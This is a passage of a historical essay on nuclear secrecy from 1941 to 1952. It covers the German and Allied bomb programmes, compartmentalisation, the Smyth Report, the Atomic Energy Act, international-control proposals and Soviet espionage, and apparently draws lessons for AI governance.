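| Soviet Union | About 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943 | German invasion; shortage of uranium | No working reactor |
| Japan | About 100 researchers | Shortage of uranium | No working reactor |

Britain had the best theoretical understanding in 1941, but its leading scientists already doubted that it could build the factories during the war. The Soviet government started a programme in 1939 but gave it much lower priority after Germany invaded in 1941. When it resumed serious work in 1943, it had only a couple of tonnes of uranium, far too little for a graphite reactor. Japan committed people to the work quickly but also lacked uranium.

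The United States had money and ample industry beyond the reach of enemy bombers. It also had many of the physicists whom Hitler had driven out of Europe, and their departure weakened the German programme.

Germany was less likely to build a bomb than the Allies feared. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed use the costs, staffing and facilities of the Manhattan Project to estimate what a German bomb would have required. They conclude that a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means. A few plutonium bombs might have been possible, but only if Germany had started a coordinated and aggressive project by about the middle of 1940. That was a year before the MAUD report and two years before Groves took over the Manhattan Project, and nobody had yet isolated any plutonium.

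### Compartmentalisation

Groves compartmentalised the project, giving each worker only the information their task required. The army vetted staff, fenced off the sites and censored communications. *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021), a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, reports Wellerstein's guess that perhaps 1 per cent of the employees knew before Hiroshima that they were working on an atomic weapon. Compartmentalisation suited the factories, where an operator could watch a dial without knowing what the plant made.

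Compartmentalisation suited research less well. Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Groves that technical progress required scientists to talk freely across specialities. Groves gave way, and the leaders of the research divisions met at regular colloquia to discuss their problems. The scientists who knew most about the bomb's design were therefore the least restricted, and Soviet spies obtained that design from Los Alamos.

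In a 1975 talk about his time at Los Alamos, the physicist Richard Feynman described how compartmentalisation could slow work. Soldiers there were running calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for, and they had solved three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them, they solved nine in the next three months. He credited this mostly to their knowing the purpose, though they also invented better methods. He also recalled that workers at Oak Ridge did not know how to store enriched uranium safely, because the army had withheld the physics that made it dangerous. These are one man's recollections from 30 years later, and nobody can say how much compartmentalisation delayed the project as a whole.

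Thermal diffusion proved an efficient first stage for the other enrichment plants, but Oppenheimer did not suggest using it until the spring of 1944. The navy had been developing it separately from the army's project. The delay probably came partly from poor communication between the services and partly from the habit of treating each method as a complete route to weapons-grade uranium.

Roosevelt also kept most of the scientists out of policy decisions, which he reserved for a small political group. Bush told the scientists not to discuss or suggest what to do with the weapon. Ord considers this a large mistake, because scientists did some of the most careful thinking about the bomb's consequences.

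### Hiding the project from Congress, the public and Germany

The project was a very large industrial undertaking but a small part of the war budget. Ord notes that its cost of $1.8 billion equalled about nine days of American war spending, and that the United States spent three times as much on tanks. The War Department could hide such a sum within larger appropriations. Its officials wanted to do so partly to keep it from Congress, because they feared that politicians would decide the bomb was a waste of money. Shapin reports that, as success neared, Groves counted seven members of Congress who had officially been told about the project. Harry Truman learned of it only when he became president on Roosevelt's death.

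Germany seems to have known very little about the American bomb programme. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) examines the conversations of ten German nuclear scientists whom the British held after the war at Farm Hall, a country house fitted with hidden microphones. When the scientists heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg suggested that some American dilettante had bluffed his government. Otto Hahn said that if the Americans really had a bomb, they had been very clever in keeping it secret.

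The recordings are imperfect evidence, since the German originals are lost and some of the men may have suspected they were being recorded. Kurt Diebner, who had run a separate research group, hardly spoke. But a message from February 1945 supports the same conclusion. German intelligence asked an agent in America, whose radio the FBI secretly controlled, where heavy water was being made and how laboratories protected workers from neutrons. By then Hanford had huge reactors that used graphite instead of heavy water. The Germans asked nothing about enrichment, and their questions would have been most useful for building a small reactor.

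Groves had also tried deception. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, Groves's biographer Stan Norris says the Americans caught German agents in 1944 and used them to send a false report to Berlin. Groves's security staff wanted the report to deny any atomic work. Groves preferred to describe a minor programme at universities that had nothing to do with the project, because he thought a small effort would be more believable than none. Wellerstein remarks that competent analysts would have asked where Fermi was.

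Security was only part of the reason for German ignorance. Germany barely tested American security, which the Soviet Union managed to penetrate. At Farm Hall, Hahn recalled that the British and Americans had published nothing on uranium fission since January 1940. His date is too early for the Americans, but he had noticed the same lack of publications that alerted Flerov in the Soviet Union. The Germans apparently drew no conclusion from it because they believed they were well ahead, and they expected the victors to want their reactor research.

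### What Germany decided

The German army took over the main uranium programme in September 1939. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor research, describes how the army reconsidered the programme in late 1941, when the war was straining the economy. On 5 December Erich Schumann, its chief scientific adviser on the project, wrote to the uranium institutes that the work had to be certain of an "application in the foreseeable future". After a conference on 16 December, the army decided to cut its funding sharply and return control to the civilian Reich Research Council.

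In June 1942, Heisenberg and other physicists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb was possible in principle but unrealistic in the time available. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* argues that this meeting, usually treated as the turning point, only confirmed the decision already taken. Speer supported a small reactor project, which continued until the end of the war. The last experiment, at Haigerloch in March 1945, failed to reach a self-sustaining reaction because the reactor was too small, according to ChemistryViews' *Forensic Investigation of Historic Uranium Samples*.

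Historians disagree about how well the Germans understood the bomb programme they had turned down. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) reports that by 1941 Heisenberg considered both the uranium and plutonium routes feasible but many years away, and that he was happy to escape the moral choice a large bomb project would have forced on him. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, took the Farm Hall tapes to show that Heisenberg could not calculate a critical mass in 1945 and so had not worked on a bomb (*The German Uranium Project*, 2000). Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, maintain that nobody in Germany had worked on a bomb or on plutonium.

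That last claim goes too far on plutonium, since Ord reports that German scientists looked for it but failed to find it because their neutron source was too weak. Ignorance also doesn't fully explain the decision. Histories of the programme cite an army report of February 1942 that put the material needed for a bomb at 10 to 100 kilograms. That range includes the MAUD figure, so some Germans had a roughly correct idea of the quantity. The army and Speer decided against the bomb because it would take too long, and given Germany's resources they were right.

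### What the Allies believed

In the month that the physicists met Speer, Compton warned Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no intelligence about German work and asked for some. He assumed that German physicists were as able as his colleagues and had started earlier. The warning also supported his case for faster work at his Chicago laboratory, but he appears to have believed it.

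The assumption was reasonable, because Germany had discovered fission, had many excellent physicists and was taking heavy water from Norway. Preston (2017) emphasises how fragmentary the intelligence was, and argues that the Allies had to prepare for the worst because they could not rule it out. They also could not have known how differently the Germans would judge the same facts. The Americans decided in mid-1942 to move from research to production, at almost the same time as the Germans confirmed that they would not.

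Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) argues that Britain already had the evidence to correct the mistake. By the summer of 1942, an informant at the Norwegian heavy-water plant had revealed that it shipped to only two addresses, a physics institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig. The article infers that German work was still experimental and blames the British for not telling the Americans. The shipments were good evidence about German reactors, but they did not settle whether Germany was building a bomb. The MAUD committee had proposed a uranium-235 bomb that needed no heavy water, and the shipments could not show whether Germany had an enrichment plant elsewhere.

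The British nevertheless soon had better intelligence, from sources including Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian chemist at a scientific publisher in Germany. By the end of 1943 they had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress towards a bomb. They could easily follow Heisenberg's movements and saw no sign of the industry that a bomb would require. Ord finds it puzzling that the Allies spied so little on German nuclear work when they went to such trouble to sabotage its heavy water supply.

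The British passed their conclusion to Groves, who agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic attack was unlikely. He refused to treat the conclusion as final while there were reports that Germany had enough uranium. By then he knew, as Frisch and Peierls had not, how large the factories had to be, and a German Oak Ridge would have been hard to hide from Allied aircraft. Oppenheimer still worried that the Germans might have found an easier way to enrich uranium. His worry was not absurd, given how well centrifuges worked after the war, but no evidence suggested that the Germans had found such a method.

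Groves created the Alsos mission in late 1943 to find out how close Germany was to building a bomb. Its officers and scientists followed the advancing armies, first in Italy and then in France and Germany, to seize documents, equipment and people. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from captured papers and other evidence that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. Groves waited for full proof, which came in the spring of 1945, when the mission captured the German laboratories and most of the leading scientists.

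Fear of a German bomb was therefore a sound reason to start the American project and to expand it in 1942, but a weak reason for urgency by early 1944. Groves could always point to what he did not know, and no intelligence service could assure him that there was no German bomb, so the lack of that assurance was a poor basis for deciding whether the race was still on.

### Why the work continued

The end of the race did not stop the project, because its leaders had other reasons for wanting a bomb. The MAUD report had argued in 1941 that a bomb would be worth developing even if the war ended first, since no country would want to be without one. In June 1943 Bush and Roosevelt discussed the possible use of the bomb against Japan. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told congressional leaders in February 1944 that America was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was describing the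 race in the past tense. The spending had also created pressure to show results. Szilard recalled that James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, said in 1945 that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined to deter Hitler. In *Rotblat Account*, an excerpt from an essay he wrote 40 years later, he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of the year he knew that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

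Rotblat was the only scientist at Los Alamos to leave for this reason. From conversations with colleagues, he gathered that many wanted to see whether the bomb would work. Some believed it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought that most had no moral doubts about the work. Security rules kept his departure from starting an argument. When he asked to go, the head of intelligence at Los Alamos produced a dossier of reports that he planned to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat showed that the reports of his conversations were false, and the officer admitted that the dossier was worthless but still made him promise not to tell anyone why he was leaving. His colleagues heard instead that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

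## Publication, classification and the plan for international control, 1944–1946

By 1944 the leaders of the Manhattan Project expected the bomb to work, and some had begun to think about what would happen to its secrets. Hardly anyone who understood the physics believed that the United States could keep its lead for long, but opinions differed on what to do about it. Niels Bohr wanted to seek agreement with the Soviet Union on joint control before anyone used the bomb. General Groves wanted to publish part of the knowledge to protect the rest. Congress placed the whole subject under a secrecy law. By the summer of 1946 the United States was trying all three, and the secrecy law conflicted with the negotiations on control.

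### Bohr's proposal to tell the Soviet Union

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned of the project when he reached England. Over the next year and a half he sent memoranda about its consequences to the British and American governments. In July 1944 he warned that without an agreement on control, "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage. He later published parts of the memoranda in *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950).

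Bohr thought the advantage of having the bomb would be temporary, because methods of producing the material for it would soon become simple enough for any large industrial nation to use. To prevent secret bomb-making, every country would then have to share its scientific discoveries and open its major factories, including military ones, to international control. Governments would be unlikely to agree to this with countries they distrusted. Bohr therefore wanted the Allies to start talking while they were still fighting on the same side, before the bomb gave them a new reason to fear one another.

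In the letter Bohr wrote only of "nations allied in the war", but he was thinking chiefly of the Soviet Union. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, he understood that openness would be out of character for the Soviet government and therefore thought it essential to consult it very early. He proposed to reveal that the project existed and to discuss how to control the results, but not to hand over designs.

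Churchill met Bohr in May 1944 and disliked the idea. Bohr tried again a few days later in a letter, *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944), also without success. Roosevelt seemed friendlier that summer, but in September he and Churchill signed a secret agreement, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) ("Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the bomb work). In it they rejected the suggestion of informing the world with a view to international control, and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities.

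Roosevelt and Churchill kept the bomb project secret from Stalin, but his spies had already reported it, so Bohr's proposal to tell him would have given away very little. It is harder to judge what the proposal could have gained, because Stalin might not have been open in return. It was never tried, and at the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

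Vannevar Bush also favoured disclosure, but only once the war had ended or the bomb had been used. *Bush's Memo of Conference*, his note of a wartime talk with Roosevelt, records him saying that there should then be "a full disclosure of almost all aspects of it". He was already preparing material for such a statement.

### The Franck Report's forecast

Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory were just as doubtful about secrecy. In June 1945 a committee of seven, chaired by the physicist James Franck and including Leo Szilard, wrote a report for the government. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) called it foolish to hope that secrecy could protect the country "for more than a few years". The basic facts were common knowledge, and Soviet physicists had understood their implications in 1940. After the war the project's scientists would scatter to universities,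 where many would keep working on closely related problems. Buying up uranium would not help either, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and was very likely to find some of its own.

The committee guessed that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima. The forecast was good but partly lucky, because the committee had expected Soviet scientists to repeat the American work by themselves and had not allowed for spies.

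Franck and his colleagues are better known for opposing a surprise attack on Japan, and their reasons had much to do with secrecy. They argued that if international control was achievable, an unannounced attack would destroy the trust that control required. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb first, in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. If control was not achievable, they thought even a demonstration might be a mistake, since an arms race would begin the morning after it. It would be better, in their view, to let other countries enter the race reluctantly, by guesswork, and without definite knowledge that the "thing does work".

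Franck and colleagues thought that if the United States waited, the American public might not pay for further work without a demonstration, and enough could leak out to start the arms race anyway. The government did not follow their advice. *The Manhattan Project*, a short history of the programme, recounts that the government's scientific panel, whose members included Oppenheimer and Fermi, disagreed with them and could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

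### What Hiroshima gave away

On 6 August 1945 Truman announced that the weapon dropped on Hiroshima was an atomic bomb, and disclosed what the project had cost and how many people it had employed. The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?* says that the secret was out once the United States had used the bomb.

The secret that came out was that an atomic bomb could be built. Every government now knew that one country had done it within a few years, and roughly what it had cost. The United States could not have kept this secret and still made any use of the bomb, because a weapon can frighten only people who believe it exists. A demonstration in the desert would also have revealed the secret.

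How much other governments learned from Hiroshima depended on what they already knew. Stalin had known about the American project for years, so the bombing mainly made him want a bomb more urgently, and within two weeks he had set up a special committee to get one. Governments without spies in the project learned much more, but they still lacked the designs, the details of the factories and the experience of people who had worked in them.

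### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves made some of the explicit knowledge about the bomb public by releasing Henry Smyth's official history of the project (Arms Control Wonk, *The Smyth Report*, 2011). Wellerstein writes in *The Smyth Report* (2017) that he knows of no other case in which a government published a history of a secret weapon within days of first using it. Officials had meant to call the history *Atomic Bombs*, but they thought the title so sensitive that they planned to stamp it on at the last moment, and in the rush they forgot.

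Bush and Conant had wanted such a report since 1944 because they thought citizens could not make sensible decisions about atomic energy without some basic facts. Groves wanted one because, once the newspapers were full of the bomb, the half a million people who had worked on it would not know what they still could not discuss. Wellerstein explains that Groves feared a great many small leaks unless he drew a clear line. In his foreword, Groves wrote that people could talk about what was in the report, but that anyone who disclosed more without permission risked severe penalties under the Espionage Act. Smyth later found it curious that such different reasoning had led to the same conclusion.

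Some officials thought the report would help the Soviet Union too much, and the British agreed to release it only under pressure. Truman approved publication himself.

For the Smyth Report, Groves and his advisers drew up the first declassification rules for the bomb. Information could appear if it was already known, if it was fairly obvious, or if it had no real bearing on making bombs. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) traces the editing of Smyth's chapter on the weapons laboratory. Smyth had meant to write everything down and let others cut the secrets later. Groves and Conant removed the work on how to assemble the bomb, including all mention of implosion, along with plutonium metallurgy and much of the chemistry. The published chapter hardly goes beyond April 1943, when the laboratory was just starting. The report has only two paragraphs on Hanford, which accounted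 for a fifth of the project's spending.

The material left in the Smyth Report was mainly nuclear physics, and many later readers took the bomb to be almost entirely the work of physicists. Angry chemists and metallurgists wrote to Smyth for years. At Los Alamos in August 1944, the divisions focused on physics made up only 20 per cent of the staff, slightly more than administration. Wellerstein attributes the report's emphasis on physics partly to Smyth's interests as a physicist and partly to security.

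Groves sensibly withheld metallurgy, because the average scientist could not do such work without supplies that were unavailable outside the project, and so was unlikely to rediscover it easily. Foreign physicists, by contrast, could work out much of the basic physics for themselves. Groves also asked Smyth to include more names, because he feared that people who felt cheated of credit would reveal secrets while claiming it.

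His rules did less to protect the general picture. The report told readers which methods of producing fissile material had worked, and roughly how. Groves thought they would soon learn this from newspapers anyway. Some critics replied that this was the most useful information to give away, since anyone who knew which methods worked could then find the details. They had a point, because the Americans had paid for several methods at once without knowing which would succeed, and a reader of the report could avoid part of that expense. But the physicist Frank von Hippel (von Hippel, in *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*) is also right that other countries had to fill in the details themselves. The Soviet Union got many of them from spies.

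### The missing sentence

Groves's staff made matters worse when they tried to withdraw information already published. The army's first edition, of only about 1,000 copies, contained a sentence about "poisoning", in which fission products absorb neutrons and hinder a reactor. Unforeseen poisoning had nearly stopped the reactors at Hanford. Groves had considered the information borderline and let it through, but the new edition from Princeton University Press in September omitted the sentence.

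The Soviet Union soon published a Russian translation, in large enough numbers for the writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn to come across a copy in a labour camp. The American physicist Arnold Kramish examined it in 1948. The translators had worked mainly from the Princeton edition, but they included, word for word, the sentence missing from that edition. Kramish concluded that at least one Soviet specialist had compared the editions in great detail.

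The sentence was easy to overlook in the first edition, but anyone who compared the two editions could see that American officials regretted printing it, and could infer that the problem mattered. The deletion also failed to hide the sentence, which appeared in the British edition and again in a 1947 American government reprint. How much the Soviet project gained is uncertain, because the translators may simply have wanted a complete text and the project had other sources on the American reactors.

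### The Atomic Energy Act and Restricted Data

The Smyth Report was meant to suffice until Congress passed a law. Truman ordered that no further information be released, and Groves at first complied happily because he expected legislation soon. When none came, he convened a committee of scientists in November 1945 to work out what else could be released.

The law could have been quite different. In *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, Wilson (2021) notes that Oppenheimer wanted to focus more on controlling materials than on controlling the knowledge in documents. Early in 1946, while a congressional committee was drafting the bill, Groves leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Wilson thinks that without the leak the category of Restricted Data might never have existed. This is hard to prove, because the spy ring was real and the story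 would probably have emerged anyway, though perhaps too late to affect the bill.

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It transferred the project from the army to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission but kept the army's strict controls on information, as *Security Classification of Information* explains. The government would own all fissile material and nearly all the plants that made it.

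The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* defined Restricted Data as "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of fissile material, or its use in producing power. It excluded only data that the Atomic Energy Commission decided could be published safely.

Under the Act, information on the listed subjects counted as Restricted Data until an official decided to release it, whereas ordinary classification begins when an official decides that a document is secret. The definition did not mention who had produced the information, where, or whether the government had paid for it. On a literal, "born-secret" reading, it covers a weapon design that a physicist works out alone at home. *How nuclear information has been hidden* (Harris, 2021), another review of Wellerstein's book, quotes him as calling the statute "open to the interpretation" that such information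 is secret whoever creates it. His wording is careful because Congress never used the phrase "born secret" in the Act.

The rules on inventions support the literal reading. Congress abolished patents on anything useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons. It also required private inventors to report such inventions to the Commission, generally within 60 days, so legislators had evidently considered discoveries made outside government laboratories.

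The criminal penalties were narrower than the definition. Disclosing Restricted Data was a crime if the person meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or had reason to believe that the data would do either. The death penalty was possible only for intent to injure, and only if a jury recommended it. Having an idea was therefore no crime, but the law on publishing one was less clear, since an author might well have reason to believe that foreign governments would read it. No court had to consider stopping a publication on these grounds until 1979. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the government most recently classified privately produced information in 2001.

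This broad definition gave the Commission a lot of discretion. Congress had told it to encourage the exchange of ideas that science needs, but the Commission soon began to withhold information that might merely embarrass it. Harris says the worst example was its secrecy about experiments in the 1940s in which American researchers injected patients with plutonium without their consent.

### The effect on allies

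Congress also barred the exchange of information with other nations on the industrial use of atomic energy until it declared, by joint resolution, that effective international controls were in place. It made no exception for Britain and Canada, which had taken part in the project.

This broke a promise that most of Congress did not know about. Roosevelt and Churchill had made it in September 1944, in the same agreement in which they rejected Bohr's proposal. Full collaboration, for both military and commercial purposes, was to continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it. After Roosevelt died, even the American officials responsible had no authenticated copy of the agreement, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for a photocopy.

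The Act could do little about information the Soviet Union had already stolen, but it was very effective at keeping information from Britain, which asked for it openly. British scientists took home what they remembered, though in principle even that was Restricted Data. In 1951, a year before Britain tested its own bomb, the U.S. Congress passed *Public Law 235*, which allowed some Restricted Data to go to other nations.

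### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

While Congress was drafting a law to protect atomic secrets, the State Department was planning how to share many of them. The United Nations had set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946, and the United States needed a proposal for it. The State Department's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) came from a committee under Dean Acheson, the undersecretary of state, but a board of consultants did most of the work. David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company, led the board, and Oppenheimer was its most influential scientist.

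The board concluded in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that no system of inspection could give reasonable security if countries ran their own reactors for peaceful purposes and only promised not to make bombs. It gave the example of a reactor that a country might legally run for power. The reactor would make plutonium anyway, so keeping the plutonium out of bombs would depend on the owner's good faith and on inspectors catching any diversion. The board expected that competing countries would suspect one another of cheating, and that the prohibition itself would tempt them to evade it.

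The board proposed transferring the dangerous activities from nations to an international Atomic Development Authority. The authority would control uranium mining, own and run the plants that made fissile material, and conduct all research on atomic explosives. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* left other research and the safer kinds of reactor to nations, under licence.

International ownership would make cheating much easier to recognise. Under national ownership, an inspector who finds a uranium mine has to find out what the ore is for. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is a violation, which the board called a "red light". Inspectors would still have to look for hidden mines and plants, but would no longer have to judge a government's intentions.

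The board had another reason for wanting the Authority to build and run plants itself. It thought an agency that only inspected them would soon fall behind the technology, fail to recognise new dangers and be unable to attract good scientists. For instance, the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge were enormous, and the board thought such plants would probably always have to be, but it added that this was "not a law of nature". The gas centrifuge later made much smaller plants possible.

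The board assumed that some reactors would be safe enough for national control if their fissile material was "denatured", or mixed with other isotopes to make it unsuitable for bombs. Denaturing proved much less dependable than the board had hoped, particularly for plutonium.

### What the plan would have disclosed

The board accepted that the American monopoly would end, and expected the situation to change profoundly within five to 20 years. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* divided the monopoly into knowledge and physical facilities. Theoretical knowledge could help a rival rule out unworkable methods, settle parts of the design and carry out several steps at the same time. This might save the rival "a year or so", or no significant time, since any country would still need a large programme lasting many years. If the United States shared some theory with other governments, its bombs and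 factories would remain on its own territory.

The United States would therefore disclose its knowledge in stages. Delegates to the United Nations needed to know enough at the start to understand the proposal and to be sure that the Americans were hiding nothing relevant. The board thought this first disclosure would be largely theory about peaceful uses, with almost no practical know-how. The Authority would later receive the knowledge it needed for each task, and weapons research might come last.

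The Atomic Energy Act fitted badly with this schedule. The board wanted to share information about peaceful uses in order to reach an agreement, but Congress forbade exchanging it until an agreement was working. A future treaty would override the Act, but too late to allow the disclosures needed to negotiate it. The only remaining option was for the American commission to declare the information safe to publish, which meant giving it to everyone.

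### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations, which he did on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but softened the board's insistence that it own mines, speaking more loosely of its "dominion" over raw materials. He also demanded swift and certain punishment for violators, and said that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to use its veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working.

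Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a different plan. Governments would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons. Within three months of it taking effect, they would destroy all existing bombs, which only the United States had. Each government would then pass laws to punish its own violators. Gromyko did not propose international ownership and refused to give up the veto.

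The two sides argued for the rest of the year without coming much closer to agreement. In July the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini in the Pacific, which made its offer to renounce them look less sincere. On 30 December the UN commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing, because the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council and no control system could work without Soviet participation. Talks dragged on until 1949. In his letter of June 1950, Bohr called them sterile and again urged countries to begin with openness.

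### Why the negotiations failed

Historians, and more recently writers on AI such as Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, have tried to explain why the plan failed. One common explanation blames Baruch's additions. Giving up the veto would have exposed the Soviet Union to punishment by a Security Council in which the United States usually had a majority. The demand also added little to the original plan, which relied on early warning. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the board expected that if a country seized the plants on its territory, other countries would have time to respond, alone or together, without needing a vote. Punishing a great power would have meant war whatever the voting rules were.

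Baruch therefore picked a damaging fight over something of little practical value, but avoiding that fight would probably not have saved the plan. Soviet delegates also objected to inspectors and to foreign ownership of Soviet industry, both central to the Acheson–Lilienthal report. Stalin's government was so secretive that it would almost certainly have disliked an international survey of its territory for uranium.

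The order of the steps was a more serious obstacle. The United States wanted controls in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs eliminated first. The board had seen that the order might decide whether other nations accepted the plan, but it left the timetable to negotiation. It had also made control of raw materials the Authority's first job, so the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits while the United States still had its bombs and factories. In a report that Soviet officials could also read, the board reassured Americans that their country would be "in a favorable position" if the plan collapsed during the transition.

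Gromyko's sequence was no more acceptable to Washington. The United States would have destroyed its weapons within months and then had little way to know whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Each government was asking the other to take the greater risk first, and neither trusted the other enough to agree.

It is also possible that no terms would have worked, because Stalin meant to have a bomb regardless. He had made it a top priority in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and the project did not slow down for the negotiations. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, five days before the vote in New York. Stalin's commitment to the project explains why he was in no hurry to agree, and it is probably the strongest reason to think a better-drafted plan would also have failed. But his conduct in 1946 is weaker evidence of how he would have answered Bohr's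 approach in 1944, before he had seen two cities destroyed and started a crash programme.

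## The Soviet and British copies of the American bomb, 1941–1952

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. It was a close copy of the plutonium bomb that the United States had dropped on Nagasaki, and its designers worked from a description that a spy had taken out of Los Alamos. Nobody on the Soviet team had worked on the American project. Britain also set out to copy the Nagasaki bomb, and tested its version in October 1952. The British team included more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos, but they had left the written records behind. The stolen papers and the Los Alamos experience were each far more useful than the open literature, yet both countries took longer than the Manhattan Project had.

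### What the spies delivered

In September 1941 John Cairncross, the private secretary to a British minister, gave Soviet intelligence a summary of the MAUD report. Ord points out that Moscow had the British findings at about the same time as the American scientists, perhaps slightly earlier. Stalin's government made little use of them at first. The historian David Holloway, whom *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes, thinks espionage would have mattered even more if Soviet leaders had paid closer attention to it during the war.

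Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, supplied the most valuable material. He joined the British programme in 1941, began spying in England, and went to Los Alamos with the British team in August 1944. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), Fuchs gave a courier in Santa Fe a description and detailed diagram of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, about six weeks before the Americans tested it. Ord dates this information to October 1945, probably because Soviet intelligence sent a written-up version to the head of the Soviet bomb project that month.

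The table lists the main deliveries. Several of the attributions are guesses.

| Date | Source | What Moscow learned |
|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | John Cairncross | The conclusions of the MAUD report |
| Early 1942 | Several people | The United States, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb |
| March 1943 | Perhaps Fuchs | A reactor could run on natural uranium and would make plutonium for a bomb |
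| Spring 1943 | Unidentified | Summaries of 237 American research papers |
| February 1945 | Perhaps Donald Maclean, a British diplomat | The United States and Britain were buying up the world's uranium |
| March 1945 | Unknown | Implosion might be useful |
| April–May 1945 | Fuchs and Theodore Hall | Methods of separating uranium isotopes |
| June 1945 | Fuchs | The design of the plutonium bomb |
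| September 1945 | David Greenglass | Parts of the implosion system |
| Probably 1945 | George Koval | The device that starts the chain reaction |

Hall was a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos when he approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. Ord says Hall gave a detailed account of the implosion bomb that October, but also that Moscow first heard of implosion in March 1945, so Hall's first report was probably less detailed. Greenglass was a machinist who worked on the explosives for the implosion bomb. Soviet intelligence recruited Koval, an American, while he was living in the Soviet Union, and he later became a radiation officer at Oak Ridge.

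Others contributed plant designs from Oak Ridge, data on a Canadian reactor and tiny samples of enriched uranium. Ord attributes the 237 summaries to an unknown physicist code-named "Perseus", though some historians of Soviet intelligence have since argued that no such person existed. One Soviet estimate put the total at 10,000 typed pages, so the spies were passing on working detail as well as ideas.

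### Why they spied, and why nobody caught them in time

Most of these people acted from political conviction. Fuchs had been a Communist Party activist in Germany before fleeing the Nazis. Soviet intelligence later paid him, but he told his courier he had accepted the money only to prove his loyalty. Hall, who had been a labour organiser as a student, said in 1944 that the Soviet Union was the only country that could be trusted with such a weapon. Since other countries would have it too, he wanted the Soviet Union to follow the work closely so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. He later claimed he had at first meant only to reveal that the project existed, which is hard to reconcile with his 1944 statement.

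The Soviet Union was also an ally, and under the Lend-Lease programme the United States openly sent it equipment, industrial information and even a kilogram of uranium, which American officials had chosen for its impurity. Soviet officials called the stolen papers "Super Lend-Lease" and flew them out through the airfield used for Lend-Lease shipments. According to Ord, Soviet recruiters seldom offered physicists money, because appeals to the good of the world worked better. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds that the penalties for spying, which could include death, would have deterred most people who wanted only money. Some spies also had help from relatives. Fuchs's sister put him in touch with his courier, and Greenglass worked with his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg.

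Fewer than one employee in a thousand was a spy, and the army mostly looked for leaks and indiscretions rather than disloyalty, as Groves told Congress after the war. Army intelligence and the FBI, which were hostile to each other, split the responsibility for catching spies. The project also needed nearly every good physicist it could get, and many of them sympathised with communism at the time.

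Compartmentalisation could not have stopped Fuchs, because his job required him to know the design he gave away. It probably did limit Greenglass, who knew his own part of the work but could not have described the whole bomb as a physicist could.

American codebreakers identified Fuchs in 1949, when they deciphered wartime messages from Soviet diplomats and found one of his reports on Los Alamos. Williams explains in *The Fuchs Case* that British and American officials wanted a confession so they would not have to reveal how they had found him. Fuchs, who was working at Britain's atomic research centre at Harwell, confessed early in 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb. Hall admitted nothing under questioning, and he went free because prosecutors could not use the deciphered messages in court without exposing the codebreaking.

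### The forecasts of the Soviet date

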